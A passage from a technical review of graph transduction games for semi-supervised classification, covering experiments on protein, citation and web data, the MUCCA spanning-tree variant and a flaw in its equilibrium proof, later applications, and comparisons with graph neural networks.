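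The second group used asymmetric similarities. The data were 451 proteins from five structural families, the citation networks Cora (2,708 machine learning papers in seven classes) and Citeseer (3,312 papers in six classes), and web pages from four university departments, which the methods had to sort into student pages and others. The plain game converged only on the proteins. Erdem and Pelillo suspected that the other graphs were too sparse, which is consistent with the problem of documents without outgoing links.

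They fixed this by replacing the links with the movements of a random surfer, who follows a link 99 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to any page. Every pair of points then has some weight, and the updates converged on every data set. This version beat a rival designed for directed graphs on the proteins, Cora and Citeseer, and about matched it on the web pages. But on Cora and Citeseer the game did better still with symmetric weights, which ignore the direction of the citations, even though the ability to handle asymmetric weights was one of the method's main selling points.

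The third group tested negative weights on two small two-class data sets, Ionosphere with 351 points and Diabetes with 768. Fifty points had labels, and the experimenters added up to 12,800 pairs of points known to belong to different classes. The game clearly beat two specialised methods on Ionosphere, and all three did about equally well on Diabetes. The results are averages over only 10 trials, and the added pairs came from the true labels, which a real user would have to get from an expert.

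The results put the game among the good methods of its time, and it accepts an unusual range of similarity measures, but they do not show a general advantage in accuracy. The computation time also grows quickly with the size of the data set. A round takes time proportional to the number of classes times the square of the number of points, and the number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of points, so doubling the data set makes the computation take about eight times as long.

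### MUCCA: the game on a spanning tree

Zappella's answer was to throw most of the edges away. His method MUCCA, short for multiclass classification algorithm, works on a spanning tree, which is a selection of edges that connects all the points without forming a cycle. It then assigns labels in four steps, without any repeated play:

1. Find the forks, which are unlabelled points where at least three branches lead to labelled points.
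2. Give each fork a label by a vote. Every labelled point that the fork can reach without passing another labelled point votes for its own label, with the weight of the lightest edge on the way. An edge counts only once for each label.
3. On every path between two points that now have labels, give all points the same label if the ends agree. If they differ, cut the path at its lightest edge and let each side take the label of its end.
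4. Give every remaining branch the label of the point where it joins one of these paths.

Zappella states a theorem that the result is always an equilibrium of the game on the tree, but the proof overlooks adjacent forks. Suppose fork F has an edge of weight 3.5 to a point labelled 1, an edge of weight 0.1 to a point labelled 3, and an edge of weight 3 to a second fork G, which has two edges of weight 2, each to a point labelled 2. In F's vote, label 1 gets 3.5, label 3 gets 0.1 and label 2 gets 2 + 2 = 4, so F takes label 2, as does G. This is not an equilibrium, because F's payoff is only 3 and would be 3.5 with label 1. The vote gives label 2 a total of 4 even though both of its votes reach F through the edge from G, which has a weight of only 3.

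For a fixed number of labels, the repair takes time proportional to the number of points. A program works from the leaves of the tree to a chosen root, recording, for each point and each label it might take, the least weight that must be cut below it. A pass back down then gives a labelling with the highest possible Φ, which is always an equilibrium. MUCCA's own running time is also linear if one treats the number of forks as a constant.

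Whatever its theory, MUCCA gave useful results. Zappella ran it ten times for each setting on the full USPS set of 9,298 digits, on 2,126 recordings of fetal heart rates in three classes, and on a network of 99,907 GitHub repositories, where the label is the main programming language and there are 40 of them. The percentages of errors were:

| Method | Digits, 0.5% labelled | Digits, 5% | Heart, 0.5% | Heart, 5% | GitHub, 0.5% | GitHub, 5% |
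|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator updates on the full graph | 14.4 | 4.6 | 40.7 | 26.3 | too slow | too slow |
| Label propagation | 43.7 | 5.8 | 28.2 | 22.2 | too slow | too slow |
| MUCCA, one minimum spanning tree | 19.1 | 5.5 | 31.3 | 27.6 | not run | not run |
| MUCCA, vote of 11 random trees | 29.6 | 6.8 | 34.0 | 24.0 | 51.9 | 42.9 |
| Weighted majority vote | 84.3 | 47.5 | 64.5 | 47.1 | 74.0 | 50.4 |

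The replicator updates were the most accurate method on the digits. On the heart recordings they were less accurate than label propagation, and also less accurate than MUCCA when there were few labels. Only MUCCA and the majority vote could run on the GitHub network. With 5 per cent of the labels, a single random tree had an error rate of 51.4 per cent, slightly higher than the majority vote's. Combining 11 trees by vote removed much of that noise.

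### Later uses

In 2018 one group used the game to classify ancient coins from photographs, and another used it to track several moving targets in a video. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation using Graph Transduction Games* (2019) uses it to transfer labels from one collection of images to a different, unlabelled one.

*Transductive Label Augmentation for Improved Deep Network Learning* (2018) combines graph transduction with neural networks. One network turns images into lists of features, the game labels the unlabelled images from those features, and another network then trains on the enlarged set. According to Vascon, in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Applications*, the advantage over training on the labelled images alone was largest when 2 per cent of the images had labels, and shrank as that share grew.

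Vascon, Frasca and colleagues (2020), in *Protein Function Prediction as a Graph-Transduction Game*, replaced the identity payoff matrix with a table of similarities between biological functions. Two proteins therefore receive a payoff even when their labels differ, provided that the labels describe similar functions. As long as the table is symmetric, both proteins still receive the same payoff and every edge remains a coordination game. Because a protein can have several functions, a labelled protein starts with its probability divided equally among them. In tests on five sets of organisms and three catalogues of functions, the method was competitive with the best network-based methods.

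In September 2026, *GERIS* (Jalili Shani, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2026) applied the game to synthetic images of Iranian licence plates. Random distortions make such images more realistic but can also make them unreadable. The players are the settings of the distortions, the labels are "correct" and "corrupt", and the weight of an edge is the inverse of the distance between two settings. Each player has 40 neighbours, and the updates stop after 20 rounds. On 2,000 settings, the method had a higher F-measure (a combination of precision and recall) than seven other classifiers, including a transformer.

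Jalili Shani and colleagues stress that this average score stayed near 79 per cent when they reduced the labelled share from 80 to 10 per cent. But the share of corrupt settings that the method caught fell from 87.9 to 69.7 per cent, and they consider keeping a corrupt setting worse than discarding a good one.

### Compared with graph neural networks

Graph neural networks are now the usual tool for this task. They combine each point's features with those of its neighbours over several layers, and learn how to combine them from the labelled points. *Training-free Graph Neural Networks and the Power of Labels as Features* (2024) describes the transductive setting as popular, and as the one used in the well-known studies of graph convolutional networks (GCN) and graph attention networks (GAT).

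No published test appears to compare the transduction game with graph neural networks directly, but both have results on Cora and Citeseer. In the 2012 experiments, error rates ranged from about 30 to 80 per cent on Cora and from 55 to 80 per cent on Citeseer, depending on the method and the number of labels. In *Evaluating Loss Functions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a GAT has error rates of 18.3 per cent on Cora and 31.8 per cent on Citeseer. Much of this gap arises because the 2012 methods used only the citations and at most 50 labels, while a graph neural network also uses the words in each paper and usually starts with 20 labels per class. A fair test would build the game's similarities from the same text and give both methods the same labels.

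The game has no parameters to train, but this sets it apart from neural methods less than it used to, because *graph neural networks* pretrained on one graph can now label others. *Neural Message Passing on Structural Interaction Graphs for Fully-Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares several of these pretrained networks on 26 benchmarks. On a network of computer products sold by Amazon, a model pretrained on a different graph reaches 84.1 per cent accuracy, against 84.7 per cent for a GCN trained on that network. On a network of Brazilian airports, the pretrained model reaches 75.4 per cent and the GCN 63.1 per cent.

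In the same comparison, neighbours are a poor guide on the Actor data set, where a plain neural network that ignores the edges gets 34.0 per cent right and a GCN gets 30.4. The transduction game would be a bad choice there, because its payoffs are based on the assumption that neighbours agree and it cannot learn otherwise.

In the game, unlabelled points influence each other's labels before anyone has confirmed them. *Graph Transductive Sharpening* (2026) similarly trains graph neural networks on their own predictions for unlabelled points as well as on the known labels.

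### Could a labelling game be zero-sum?

No published labelling method appears to use a truly zero-sum polymatrix game, and the four-cell identity explains why. If two unlabelled points receive payoffs wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ for agreeing, the identity holds on the edge between them only if wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ = 0, so one point must gain from sharing a label exactly what the other loses. Rescaling the players' payoffs relaxes this equality, but the two weights must still have opposite signs. This fits an evader and an inspector, but it is hard to think of a similarity between two images or two proteins that behaves this way.
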